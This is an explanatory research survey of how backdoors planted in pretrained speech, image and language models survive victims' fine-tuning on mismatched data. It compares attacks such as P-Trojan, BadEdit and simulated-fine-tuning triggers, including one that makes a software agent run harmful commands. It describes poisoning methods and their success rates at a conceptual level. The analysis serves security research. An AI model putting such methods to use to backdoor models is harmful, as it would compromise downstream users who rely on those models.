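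Even just to cause errors, an attacker needed a good guess about which layers the victim's head would use. Some heads use only the model's last layer, while others combine all the layers. When Yun and colleagues made the siren change the last of HuBERT's 12 transformer layers, transcription still failed, with an error rate of 96.2%. But speaker identification accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 74.3%, and emotion recognition stayed at 63.1%. A head that combines layers can still use the earlier ones, which this version of the attack left intact. Changing the fourth layer worked better because the damage carried through to all the later layers.

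Longer fine-tuning weakened the attack on word transcription. In the main experiment, the victim trained on 10 hours of labelled speech for 25,000 updates. When the victim trained the whole model for 80,000 updates on at least 80 hours of speech, the error rate with the siren fell below 20%. This took about 13 times as much training time, and Yun and colleagues say word transcription is the only one of the nine tasks with enough labelled data for this.

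## Image models: from a new hospital to a new style of digit

An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer usually has to predict something about the victim's classes. Jin and colleagues assume the attacker knows what kind of task the victim will have and one class it will include, but has different images from the victim's. Their tests vary how different those images are.

The victims in these tests nearly always fine-tune every layer of the network. The latent backdoor ties a trigger to the features of a guessed class, while NeuBA ties it to a fixed representation. After the victim fine-tuned every layer, each attack changed the predicted class of fewer than 3% of images.

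### Rehearsing the victim's fine-tuning

Suppose an attacker expects a hospital to build a pneumonia detector. The attacker can't get the hospital's X-rays but can collect proxy data, a small public set that includes pneumonia cases.

The attacker fine-tunes several copies of a pretrained image model on the proxy data, as stand-ins for the model the victim will eventually have. The attacker then looks for a single faint pattern that pushes all of the copies towards the target class. With K simulated models f₁ to f_K, the pattern δ should give a low value of

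(1/K) Σₖ L(fₖ(x + δ), target class)

averaged over the proxy images x. L is low when a model puts the image in the target class. A pattern that works on several slightly different models has a better chance of working on the victim's model, which won't exactly match any of them. RIPPLe used proxy data to anticipate only the victim's first training step, whereas these simulations cover a whole fine-tuning run.

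The resulting trigger covers the entire image but changes each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Before releasing the model, the attacker trains it on correctly labelled proxy images, so that it learns the real task, and on a small share of images with the trigger and the target label. The victim then adds a new task head and fine-tunes the model on clean images.

The table lists the main results from the smallest apparent gap to the largest. The flip rate is the strict one, which excludes images the model already put in the target class without the trigger. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over five runs.

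| Victim's images | Model | Clean accuracy | Flip rate | Best older attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, tested on an unseen hospital | ResNet-50 | 88.0 | 71.8 ± 12.3 | 63.3 |
| Tissue slides, tested on an unseen hospital | DINOv2 | 99.3 | 40.5 ± 13.9 | 23.2 |
| Aerial images from another collection | ResNet-50 | 89.0 | 87.5 ± 1.6 | 17.9 |
| Aerial images from another collection | CLIP | 92.3 | 48.9 ± 17.3 | 1.3 |
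| Aerial images from another collection | DINOv2 | 91.3 | 39.7 ± 9.2 | 5.3 |
| Handwritten digits instead of house numbers | ResNet-18 | 99.4 | 0.04 ± 0.05 | not reported |

ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are image classifiers of different sizes. CLIP was trained on pictures paired with captions, and DINOv2 on pictures without labels. Besides the latent backdoor and NeuBA, the older attacks include Hibernated Backdoor, which trains the model so that clean and triggered images produce similar gradients, and FAB, which simulates fine-tuning while it trains the model.

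### A hospital the model has not seen

The tissue images come from Camelyon17, a set of small patches from slides of lymph nodes. The model classifies each patch by whether it contains tumour, and the attacker wants it to output "no tumour". *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests of how models perform on unfamiliar data, includes patches from five hospitals. The hospitals differ in their patients and in how they stain the slides and capture the images. Earlier work on similar datasets suggests that staining matters most.

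In Jin and colleagues' test, the victim fine-tunes a model on images from three hospitals and then uses it on images from a fourth, which tend to be darker. The attacker apparently uses different images from the same three hospitals. The attacker's data therefore closely matches the fine-tuning data, and the mismatch is between the fine-tuning data and the images the model is later used on.

The three familiar hospitals have only conventional attack success rates, which include healthy patches. The ResNet-50 backdoor's conventional rate fell from 97.8% at those hospitals to 91.9% at the new one. Half the patches are healthy, so if the model called all of those healthy with the trigger present, the share of tumour patches it called healthy fell from about 96% to about 84%. The strict rate at the new hospital is lower, at 71.8%, because it excludes tumours that the model missed even without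 the trigger. With CLIP, the conventional rate was 73.3% at both the familiar hospitals and the new one.

The change of hospital therefore weakened the attack only slightly. Older methods also handled it easily. With ResNet-50, Hibernated Backdoor reached 63.3% and FAB 58.3%, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. In a separate comparison over ten paired runs, the new attack beat Hibernated Backdoor by only 3.6 points on the conventional measure.

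### Aerial images from another collection

In the next test, the attacker's and victim's data actually come from different sources. The attacker poisons with RESISC and the victim fine-tunes on UC Merced, both collections of aerial images sorted by what they show. *Deep Discriminative Representation Learning with Attention Map for Scene Classification* (2019) lists 31,500 images in 45 classes for RESISC and 2,100 images in 21 classes for UC Merced. A pixel can cover from 0.2 to 30 metres of ground in most RESISC classes, but always covers 0.3 metres in UC Merced.

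The target class is "parking lot", which both collections include. At least 24 of the attacker's other classes are missing from the victim's dataset, so this test changes the label space as well as the source of the images.

Jin and colleagues measured the gap by running the images through a network and comparing the resulting features. For scale, they also compared two halves of RESISC.

| Comparison | Distance between average features, class by class | Distance between overall averages | FID |
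|---|---|---|---|
| One half of RESISC and the other | 0.168 | 0.038 | 0.0148 |
| RESISC and UC Merced | 0.454 | 0.238 | 0.1590 |

FID, the Fréchet Inception distance, compares the spread of the features as well as their averages. If the two sets have average features μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, it is

|μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The two collections are 2.7 to 10.7 times as far apart as the two halves of RESISC, depending on the measure. The paper gives no such distances for the hospitals or the digits, so we can't tell from these numbers how large a gap a backdoor can survive.

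The backdoor survived this mismatch with no visible loss. When the victim fine-tuned on other RESISC images, the conventional success rate was 87.1% for ResNet-50 and 60.4% for CLIP. With UC Merced, the rates were 94.1% and 61.0%. UC Merced has fewer classes, so parking lots make up a larger share of its images, but that explains only two or three points of ResNet-50's increase.

UC Merced may simply be an easier target. It has fewer classes to compete with "parking lot", and its smaller size may mean the victim trains for fewer steps, leaving less chance to overwrite the backdoor. An attacker with UC Merced's own images might have done better, and without that comparison we don't know how much the mismatch reduced the attack's success.

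Even on RESISC, with closely matched data, full fine-tuning removed most of the older attacks' effect. With ResNet-50, FAB's conventional success rate there was only 22.4% and Hibernated Backdoor's was 12.3%. Their low scores on UC Merced therefore don't show that a change of collection defeats them.

*BackWeak* (2025) reports another change of dataset that did not weaken the attack. The attacker poisoned a model with part of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The victim then fine-tuned it on either the rest of CIFAR-10 or CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes. The poisoned model's accuracy on CINIC-10 was only 64.6%, but the trigger succeeded even more often after fine-tuning on CINIC-10 than on CIFAR-10.

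That victim used distillation, training a new model to imitate the poisoned model's outputs throughout its training. CINIC-10 contains CIFAR-10 images mixed with shrunken photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection. Both facts make the test easier for the attacker than if the victim had fine-tuned on a wholly separate dataset.

### House numbers and handwritten digits

SVHN contains colour photographs of house numbers and MNIST contains handwritten digits, but both have the same ten classes. Jin and colleagues poisoned ResNet-18 models with SVHN, using "2" as the target class, and tested them in three ways.

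| Victim fine-tunes on | Model tested on | Clean accuracy | Classified as "2" without trigger | Classified as "2" with trigger | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | House numbers | 97.4 | 15.8 | 54.1 | 45.2 |
| House numbers | Handwritten digits | 89.2 | 10.5 | 11.6 | 1.1 |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten digits | 99.4 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 0.04 |

A victim who fine-tunes on handwritten digits gets an excellent classifier with no measurable backdoor. Overwriting during fine-tuning isn't needed to explain this, because the models in the middle row have exactly the same weights as those in the top row, and changing the test images alone reduced the flip rate from 45.2% to 1.1%.

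The models still classified 89.2% of the handwritten digits correctly, so their ability to recognize digits carried over to the new style far better than the trigger did.

A backdoor can therefore fail while its rule is still in the weights, because the trigger may no longer activate the rule when the surrounding image looks different. Both this and forgetting could be at work in the bottom row, but the experiment can't separate them because the change of images had already removed almost all of the backdoor's effect before fine-tuning. One test would be to show the models fine-tuned on handwritten digits house numbers with the trigger. If the flip rate rose again, the backdoor would have survived fine-tuning.

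With film reviews, by contrast, a trigger that Yang and colleagues planted using short reviews still worked on long ones. It lost most of its effect only when the victim also fine-tuned the model.

The difference may come from how the two kinds of trigger enter a network. A trigger word has the same embedding in every text, while an image trigger adds small amounts to existing pixel values, and its effect depends on those values. Suppose a unit in an image network outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, as most units in a ResNet do. If a house number gives the unit an input of 2 and the trigger raises it to 3, the output rises by 1. If a handwritten digit gives it an input of −3 and the trigger raises that to −2, the output stays at zero, and the unit passes no sign of the trigger to later layers. Nobody has checked whether this happened in the digit test.

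### Other evidence that changed images can stop a trigger

Jin and colleagues also added random noise to the UC Merced images. The success rates in this test are the conventional ones, for ResNet-50.

| Strength of noise | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5 | 93.9 |
| 0.02 | 88.6 | 91.8 |
| 0.05 | 84.2 | 78.2 |
| 0.10 | 74.1 | 36.3 |
| 0.20 | 50.8 | 4.0 |

Noise of 0.10 lowered the model's accuracy by 15 points and the attack's success rate by 58. At 0.20 the model still recognised half the images, but the success rate was no higher than 1 in 21, the share of parking lots expected if all 21 classes were equally common. If the noise is on the same scale as the trigger, whose largest change is about 0.03, the noise masked the trigger. Handwritten digits are not noisy, so this probably does not explain the digit result. In both tests, the trigger failed on images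 that the model could still classify.

In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) found the same kind of failure in models that answer questions about pictures. They used an image generator to redo the attacker's training pictures in an expressionist or a realist style. They then trained one such model, OpenFlamingo, on the result, with triggers in 5% of the examples, and tested it on ordinary photographs. They did not fine-tune the model on clean data afterwards, so nothing could have overwritten the backdoor.

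| Trigger | Success after expressionist training pictures | Success after realist training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 7.7 | 14.3 |
| Pattern blended into the whole picture | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| Change to the picture's low frequencies | 51.5 | 1.0 |
| Slight warping of the picture | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The trigger's design mattered as much as the gap. The blended pattern was unaffected, while the patch nearly stopped working. Liang and colleagues suggest that the model had not learned to separate the patch from the style of the pictures around it. They examined which parts of a photograph influenced the model and found that the patch had some influence, but the rest of the scene had more.

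A trigger that covers the whole image doesn't guarantee that the backdoor will survive, since the trigger in the digit test also covered the whole image. That trigger was probably much fainter than the blended one, because Jin and colleagues limited how much it could change any pixel.

The patch recovered when the attacker had a few of the original pictures. Its success rate stayed high even when originals made up only 10% of the training pictures and the rest were in the altered style. An attacker may therefore not need all of the proxy data to resemble the victim's images, as long as some of it does. Jin and colleagues did not try adding a few handwritten digits to the house numbers, which would test whether this also works after full fine-tuning.

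### New subjects in the same kind of photograph

The digit test keeps the classes and changes the look of the images. *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does roughly the reverse. The attacker uses ImageNet as proxy data, and the victims fine-tune a CLIP model on one of five other collections, which cover general objects, pets, flowers, food, and indoor and outdoor scenes. Like ImageNet, these collections consist mostly of ordinary photographs.

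The attack also simulates the victim's fine-tuning on proxy data. It succeeded between 99.2% and 99.7% of the time on all five collections. Plain data poisoning lost much more effectiveness, and how much depended on the collection.

| Victim's collection | Plain data poisoning, before fine-tuning | Plain data poisoning, after | *Dormant Backdoor*, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 91.2 | 4.5 | 99.2 |
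| Flowers102 | 99.5 | 20.6 | 99.2 |
| Food101 | 99.8 | 40.2 | 99.6 |
| OxfordPets | 99.4 | 57.0 | 99.6 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 97.9 | 63.6 | 99.7 |

Together with the digit result, this suggests that an image trigger's survival may depend more on how the images look than on what they show, but the two studies differ in too many ways to establish this. In the tests with ImageNet as the proxy, the victims used LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen, and trained on only 16 images per class. This was a much weaker test of the backdoor's survival than full fine-tuning on a large dataset.

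Li, Wang and colleagues tested full fine-tuning once and reported a success rate of 96.5%. But the test appears to use their easier setting, in which the attacker has half the classes in the victim's collection and the victim fine-tunes on the other half. It therefore provides little evidence about full fine-tuning after poisoning with ImageNet.

They say the attack needs no knowledge of the victim's task. They argue that a common concept such as "dog" has a similar representation in every collection, which gives the trigger a stable target. In their tests, however, the target was always the first class in the victim's dataset. An attacker who wanted a particular error would still have to guess a class that the victim uses.

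A victim's use of LoRA does not always help the attacker. In a single run, Jin and colleagues adapted a poisoned ResNet-18 to house numbers with LoRA, changing 2.5% of the parameters. The attack success rate was 55.0%, almost the same as the 54.1% under full fine-tuning.

### When the victim has the poisoned images

A closer match is not always better for the attacker. In most of Jin and colleagues' tests, the attacker and victim share no images. But in one test on RESISC, the victim received clean, correctly labeled copies of the 919 images the attacker had poisoned, which came from classes other than "parking lot".

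| Share of poisoned images the victim also has | Clean accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.9 | 99.6 ± 0.3 |
| 25% | 85.2 | 45.8 ± 49.6 |
| 50% | 85.6 | 49.4 ± 49.1 |
| 75% | 86.4 | 6.4 ± 9.8 |
| 100% | 83.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

The backdoor worked almost perfectly with no overlap and disappeared with complete overlap. At 25% and 50% overlap, individual runs ended very differently, with intervals of nearly 50 points, so the averages are a poor guide to what a particular attacker should expect.

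The faintness of the trigger may explain this. A triggered image and its clean copy are almost identical, so when the victim trains on the copy with the correct label, this also affects how the model classifies the triggered version. The attacker's training may also have tied the target class partly to those particular images, and training on the clean copies would directly counteract that link.

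The result was quite different for text. Kurita and colleagues poisoned a model with the victim's own SST-2 sentences, and their trigger still flipped every negative review after gentle fine-tuning on the clean versions.

Image backdoors can also survive overlap. In the matched house-number test, the victim's data included the SVHN images that the attacker had used, and the flip rate was still 45.2%. Dilution may explain the difference from the aerial test. The house-number victim had about 600,000 images, and in a related test the attacker poisoned 3,650 house numbers, or about 0.6% of that total. The 919 clean copies in the aerial test would make up about 5% of RESISC's roughly 19,000 training images, and more if the victim used only some of them.

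This also means that 45.2% may underestimate what the attack achieves with separate images of house numbers. If so, the drop to 1.1% on handwritten digits is even larger.

### How good the rehearsal has to be

Because the trigger depends on simulated victims, Jin and colleagues made the simulations worse in several ways. They used images of house numbers for both the attacker and the victim, and reported conventional success rates.

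| The attacker's simulated models | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Five, with a mixture of training settings | 50.8 ± 6.6 |
| Five, trained with different update rules or on only part of the network | 58.1 (one run) |
| Five, trained on a tenth of the house numbers | 38.3 ± 2.5 |
| Five, trained for only 250 steps | 25.8 ± 0.7 |

Simulating the wrong training method did no harm in the one run that tested it. Stopping the simulations early did the most damage. A rate of 25.8% leaves a fairly weak backdoor, since about one house number in ten belongs to the target class on average. A trigger based on one simulated model was unreliable. Three models gave better results, and using more than five added little.

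The attacker needed surprisingly few images for the poisoning. The attack's success rate was 55.3% when the attacker used 3,000 images of house numbers and 51.8% when the attacker used 73,000. In the 3,000-image case, the victim had about 201 times as many images as the attacker.

In all these tests, the proxy images were also house numbers, so the tests measure the effect of having too few images or training too briefly, but not of using images from the wrong source. An attacker who carefully simulates fine-tuning on house numbers may get a trigger that suits house numbers very well but does not suit handwritten digits at all.

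### Learning the victim's task along with the backdoor

Jin and colleagues think their attack survives largely because the poisoned model learns the real task as well as the trigger. During poisoning on RESISC, a ResNet-50 learned the trigger first. Its attack success rate passed 90% when it classified only about 20% of clean images correctly. The team saved copies of the model as its clean accuracy improved, fine-tuned each copy, and measured how much of the backdoor was left.

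Copies with higher clean accuracy tended to keep a stronger backdoor, with a correlation of 0.54 on a scale from −1 to 1. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the backdoor coming to rely on the same features as the real task, which the victim's training tends to preserve. A simpler possibility is that a model that already performs the task has less to learn, so fine-tuning changes it less.

A correlation of 0.54 means clean accuracy accounts for about 29% of the variation in survival (0.54² ≈ 0.29). The reported p-value of about 0.001 implies roughly 34 copies, apparently from only five training runs. Copies from the same run are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

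The more accurate copies had also trained on the trigger for longer. Once a backdoor's success rate is above 90%, it can't rise much further, even if the backdoor is getting stronger. Some of the benefit credited to the real task could therefore come from the extra training on the trigger. Training one set of models on the real task before introducing the trigger, and giving every model the same number of triggered images, would help separate the effect of the real task from that of the extra training.

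Learning the task is not enough in any case. The next table compares the attacks on RESISC with ResNet-50.

| Attack | Clean accuracy after poisoning | Attack success rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues' attack | 92.2 | 87.1 |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 68.1 | 12.3 |
| FAB | 2.8 | 22.4 |
| NeuBA | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Latent backdoor | 0.3 | 2.3 |

Hibernated Backdoor learned much of the task and FAB learned almost none of it, but FAB's backdoor still worked better. Copies of the Hibernated Backdoor model with higher clean accuracy tended to have slightly weaker backdoors (correlation −0.46), and the backdoor success rate was always below 20%.

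The choice of trigger seems to explain much of the difference. Jin and colleagues repeated their attack, replacing the pattern they had optimised on simulated victims with random noise, a wave pattern or the latent backdoor's trigger. These triggers could also reach high success rates during poisoning, but fine-tuning on clean aerial images largely erased their effect.

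## A sentiment backdoor after training on mathematics and code

A classifier can no longer perform its old task once a victim gives it a new task head. A generative language model does not need a new head because it gives every answer as text, whether it is labelling a film review "positive" or "negative" or solving a mathematics problem. It uses the same output layer for both tasks, which scores every token (a word or part of a word) that the model could write next. A victim who trains the model on mathematics keeps that layer, and the model can usually still classify reviews afterwards.

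Researchers can therefore plant a backdoor in a sentiment task, train the model on mathematics, and then test whether the trigger still works on film reviews. This test shows whether the victim's training erased the backdoor, but not whether the trigger affects the model's answers to mathematics problems, which matters more to someone building a mathematics tutor.

### Two rounds of clean training

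Cui and colleagues ran this test on three small models: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. They used SST-2 film reviews to plant the backdoors. In the three attacks that poison training data, the attacker wanted the model to answer any review containing the trigger with "sorry, I cannot answer that." This makes the results easier to interpret than those for classifiers, because an unpoisoned model would be unlikely to refuse to classify a film review.

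The victim then trained each model twice. The first round used 5,000 clean SST-2 reviews, which Cui and colleagues considered the worst case for the attacker. The second used 5,000 mathematics word problems with written solutions from GSM8K and 467 short programming exercises from MBPP. In both rounds, the victim went through the data three times.

They compared four attacks. The first, plain data poisoning, used a fixed string of rare tokens as its trigger. The second searched for the trigger with the lowest poisoning loss before poisoning the model. The third edited the model's weights directly, and the fourth was their own method, P-Trojan.

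*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the weight-editing method. It treats part of a layer as a lookup table, in which one internal representation retrieves another. The attacker edits the table so that the trigger retrieves a representation that leads to the attacker's output. This takes only 15 examples, and Li, Li and colleagues report success rates near 100% even after fine-tuning.

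Each cell below gives the trigger's success rate on SST-2 reviews at release, after clean SST-2, and after mathematics and code.

| Attack | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain data poisoning | 100 → 70 → 10 | 46 → 0 → 0 | 87 → 4 → 2 |
| Loss-optimised trigger | 100 → 91 → 15 | 100 → 4 → 17 | 100 → 77 → 29 |
| Weight editing | 69 → 48 → 51 | 53 → 54 → 52 | 49 → 53 → 55 |
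| P-Trojan | 100 → 100 → 99 | 100 → 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 → 100 |

Cui and colleagues define persistence as the success rate after fine-tuning divided by the success rate at release. P-Trojan's persistence was 99% to 100% in all three models. Every success rate is a whole number, so each test may have used only 100 prompts, and differences of a few points mean little.

The weight-editing results may not show a backdoor. For this attack, Cui and colleagues followed the original *BadEdit* set-up, in which the attacker's output for a sentiment task is one of the labels. If they kept that output, a model that ignored the trigger would still have a success rate of about 50%, because it would give about half the reviews that label anyway. The smallest model's results fit this explanation. At release, it classified only 70.2% of clean reviews correctly and had a success rate of 69%, which could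 happen if it favoured one label. After training on clean SST-2, its accuracy rose to 90.3% and its success rate fell to 48%. If the output was a refusal instead, the backdoor was real and neither round changed it much after that first drop.

### Film reviews can erase more than mathematics

Fine-tuning on clean film reviews can almost erase a sentiment backdoor, even though these reviews are much closer to the attacker's data than mathematics and code are. In Qwen 1.5B, the loss-optimised trigger fell from 100% to 4% after clean SST-2, and in Llama, plain data poisoning fell from 87% to 4%. Plain poisoning in Qwen 1.5B fell to 0% before the victim used any mathematics, but this is weaker evidence because that backdoor started at only 46%.

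In other cases, the second round of training, on mathematics and code, did more damage than the first, on film reviews. The loss-optimised trigger lost 9 points in the first round and 76 in the second in Qwen 0.5B, and 23 and then 48 in Llama. Plain poisoning in Qwen 0.5B lost 30 points in the first round and 60 in the second.

These comparisons don't quite isolate the effect of either kind of data. A backdoor at 4% can barely fall further in the second round. One at 91% may already be close to failing, in which case the film reviews caused part of the later drop.

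One likely reason film reviews can be so destructive to the backdoor is that they train the model to follow a review with "positive" or "negative". A triggered review looks mostly like a clean one, so this training also makes the model less likely to refuse triggered reviews. Mathematics problems don't train the model to answer reviews, so they can damage the backdoor only by changing weights that the model uses for both the backdoor and mathematics.

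In Qwen 1.5B, the loss-optimised trigger partly recovered in the second round, from 4% to 17%. With 100 prompts, chance alone would rarely produce a rise that large. The victim's data never contained the trigger, so part of the rule had probably survived training on the film reviews. Similarly, grammar rules survived inside Luo and colleagues' models after the models stopped following them.

Other studies disagree about how well backdoors survive training on unrelated data. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), the backdoor is a special instruction that makes a model repeat the examples a victim fine-tuned it on. It kept working as the victim's training increased from one pass over the data to ten, which the paper attributes to the instruction being very different from those in the victim's data. The model reproduced more of the examples after more passes, but that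 could be because it had memorised them better.

*Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports the opposite. Later training on clean code-generation data removed the backdoors, even though it did not directly override the trigger. An attack counted as successful only if the model reproduced a hard-coded key exactly, so slight damage to the backdoor could have looked like complete removal.

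The choice of test data also matters. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) used SST-2 to poison FLAN-T5-large, another model that answers in text. They then fine-tuned it on 20,000 clean reviews from Yelp or Amazon.

| Tested on | Before clean fine-tuning | After Yelp | After Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 99.6 | 65.1 | 58.6 |
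| IMDb | 34.6 | 11.4 | 8.2 |
| Yelp | 36.6 | 5.8 | 8.6 |
| Amazon | 36.7 | 7.9 | 6.7 |

After fine-tuning on Yelp, the trigger still worked on about two-thirds of reviews of the type the attacker used, but on only 5.8% of the type the victim used. Cui and colleagues measured success on the attacker's original task, so their high rates may overstate how well the attack would work on the text a victim's system handles.

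### Choosing a trigger that agrees with the task

P-Trojan aims to make the victim's clean training maintain the backdoor. RIPPLe adjusted the model's weights to reduce conflict between the poisoning and clean gradients, while P-Trojan adjusts the trigger, searching for a string of tokens whose poisoning gradient points in a similar direction to the gradient of the clean sentiment task. It then uses that string in otherwise ordinary data poisoning. The triggers were 3 tokens long for Qwen 0.5B, 10 for Qwen 1.5B and 15 for Llama.

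The main evidence that this agreement matters is the comparison of P-Trojan's trigger (cosine similarity 0.60) with plain poisoning's (0.20). Their success rates match the results for Qwen 0.5B. Cui and colleagues do not report the cosine similarity of the loss-optimised trigger, which would have been a useful third case. That trigger kept a 91% success rate in the same model, so its similarity should fall between the other two if cosine similarity explains survival.

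They also derive a limit on how much fine-tuning can raise the poisoning loss L_P:

L_P(θ + δ) ≤ L_P(θ) + (β/2)Δ² − vΔGc

Here δ is the change fine-tuning makes to the weights θ, Δ is the size of that change, and c is the cosine similarity. β limits how sharply the poisoning loss can curve as the weights change, and v and G are positive constants that depend on the size of the gradients. The middle term raises the bound as the weights move further, and the last term lowers it when the gradients point in similar directions.

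According to this formula, the poisoning loss cannot rise as long as

Δ ≤ 2vGc/β

If the other quantities stay the same, increasing c from 0.20 to 0.60 triples the distance the weights can move before the backdoor can weaken under the formula. Even perfect agreement would not protect a backdoor if the weights moved far enough. Without values for the constants, we can't tell whether three passes over SST-2 would keep the weights within the safe distance.

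The formula also assumes that the model does not get worse at the clean sentiment task, and the proof treats the victim's update as a step along that task's gradient. This is reasonable for a victim who trains on SST-2. The proof gives no guarantee when the victim trains on mathematics, because the mathematics gradient may conflict with the backdoor even when the sentiment gradient agrees with it.

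Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, give an explanation based more on curvature. They changed the weights of poisoned models by controlled amounts and found that ordinary poisoning often leaves a backdoor in a narrow "basin", where the poisoning loss is low at the released weights but rises sharply around them. Even modest fine-tuning can then push the model out of the basin, whether or not the new data are related to the backdoor. They also developed an attack that widens the basin, and its success rate stayed high after clean training on film reviews, mathematics or general instructions.

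### The second round also contained film reviews

P-Trojan's backdoor persisted almost perfectly after training on mathematics and code, but this second round of training also included clean film reviews from SST-2. Mixing in such data is called replay, and it helps a model remember an earlier task. For the two larger models, the victim added 2,000 reviews to the 5,467 mathematics and code examples, so reviews made up more than a quarter of the data.

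Cui and colleagues also trained the poisoned Qwen 1.5B without replay, and with FREEZE, a method that leaves some weights unchanged. Before this round, the trigger worked 100% of the time and accuracy on clean SST-2 reviews was 94.3%.

| Second round | Trigger success | SST-2 accuracy | Mathematics accuracy | Code accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code only | 67 | 80.8 | 46.0 | 45.8 |
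| With replayed film reviews | 100 | 87.8 | 41.0 | 46.2 |
| With some weights frozen | 100 | 95.0 | 58.2 | 9.8 |

Without the reviews, the backdoor weakened and the model got worse at the task the attacker had tied the backdoor to. Replay fully preserved the backdoor but only partly preserved the model's performance on the task. Freezing some weights preserved both, but the model hardly learned to write code.

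In the same model, fine-tuning on clean film reviews removed the backdoor planted by plain data poisoning but helped the P-Trojan backdoor survive. A close match between the attacker's poisoning data and the victim's fine-tuning data can therefore help or hurt the attacker, depending on the trigger.

Even 67% is far higher than the 0% and 17% that the other data-poisoning attacks reached in this model with replay. But the 100% figure applies to a victim who continues to train on the attacker's chosen task, and someone who downloads a model only to build a mathematics tutor has no reason to include film reviews. The 67% figure is closer to that situation, although the victim in that test had also trained on clean SST-2 in the first round.

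The model may have forgotten less about sentiment than its scores suggest. After training on mathematics, it might respond to a review with reasoning that the scoring method could not classify as "positive" or "negative". This would lower its measured accuracy even if it still understood the review. It might also give such reasoning in place of some refusals. Reading the answers marked wrong would show whether this happened.

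It is also unclear whether the smallest model, Qwen 0.5B, received replay data. According to the published results table, the second round included replay, but according to the appendix, only the two larger models received the 2,000 reviews. If Qwen 0.5B received none, P-Trojan's backdoor kept a 99% success rate after training on mathematics and code alone. SST-2 accuracy also stayed high, at 90.9%, so this would still fit the idea that the backdoor lasts as long as the model can do the backdoored task.

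Plain data poisoning did not follow that pattern. In Qwen 0.5B, its success rate fell from 70% to 10% in the second round, while SST-2 accuracy rose slightly, from 91.1% to 91.8%. A model can therefore lose a backdoor and still perform the task well. The connection between backdoor success and task accuracy seems to depend on how well the trigger's gradient aligns with the task's.

After training with replay, Qwen 1.5B with P-Trojan's backdoor solved 41.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 58.9% for an unpoisoned model after the same training. The other attacks lowered its score by only four or five points. A victim who knew what score to expect might notice the larger drop. The two smaller models had no similar drop, so this may have been a problem with one run.

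### Changing the order and the task

A victim interested in mathematics would probably train on it without first training on film reviews. Cui and colleagues tested this order in Qwen 1.5B, training on mathematics and code before the clean film reviews of SST-2. P-Trojan's success rate was 99% after mathematics and code, and 98% after SST-2.

They do not say whether the mathematics and code round included replay this time. It may have, because SST-2 accuracy after that round was 90.4%, well above the 80.8% in the earlier run without replay. If it did, the test shows that order matters little when film reviews are present in both rounds. If it did not, the earlier fall to 67% needs another explanation. For example, the first round of film reviews might have weakened the backdoor without lowering its success rate.

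The attack also worked with a backdoor in mathematics instead of sentiment. The trigger's success rate was 100% after each round, and the model's accuracy on mathematics was 52.1% after the first and 51.5% after the second. The model again kept its ability at the task, so this result doesn't show what would happen to the backdoor if the model lost that ability.

In another test, the attacker poisoned with SST-2 and the victim fine-tuned on SST-5, which sorts film-review sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive. P-Trojan again kept a 100% success rate. This is limited evidence that a backdoor can survive a change of label space, because the test was easy in two ways. Both datasets come from the same collection of film reviews, so the texts hardly changed. The attacker's output was also a refusal, which was not a class in either dataset, so going from two classes to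 five did not remove the backdoor's output.

A trigger meant to make the model label bad reviews "positive" would be a harder test, because the model would have to choose between "positive" and "very positive" or might settle on "neutral". A classifier with a new task head would be a harder test still. Cui and colleagues give no SST-5 result for plain data poisoning, so we don't know whether P-Trojan was necessary.

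### Results in a larger model

The largest model in these experiments had 1.5 billion parameters. Cui and colleagues suggest that optimising the trigger matters more in larger models, because plain poisoning had a 100% success rate at release in Qwen 0.5B but only 46% in Qwen 1.5B. Trigger length also differed between the models, so size may not be the reason. Their main tests used one refusal sentence as the attacker's output and covered only sentiment, mathematics and code. They report one figure for each setting, with no measure of variation between runs. They also do not give the victim's learning rate, which strongly affected survival in Li and colleagues' experiments with BERT.

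P-Trojan had a much smaller advantage in a later test. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that works as a software-engineering agent. The trigger was meant to make the agent issue a harmful command. After clean fine-tuning on software tasks, P-Trojan succeeded in 52 of 100 tests, compared with 40 of 100 for an ordinary backdoor. With so few tests, chance could account for some of the gap.

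The attacker and the victim both used software-engineering data, so a mismatch between tasks does not explain the lower survival. The larger model, longer training or more complicated output could have made the backdoor harder to preserve. The method may also have worked less well after Zhan and colleagues adapted it.

Zhan and colleagues found that survival also depends on how strong a backdoor is at release, which they measure by its poisoning loss. They made several versions of one poisoned model with different strengths but similar agreement between the gradients. After clean fine-tuning, the success rate was 23% for the weakest versions and up to 95% for the strongest. In Qwen 1.5B, the loss-optimised trigger and P-Trojan both started at 100%, but only P-Trojan was still above 4% after a round of training on clean film reviews. A difference in strength at release could partly explain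 this result.

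## Generative models fine-tuned for uses the attacker did not foresee

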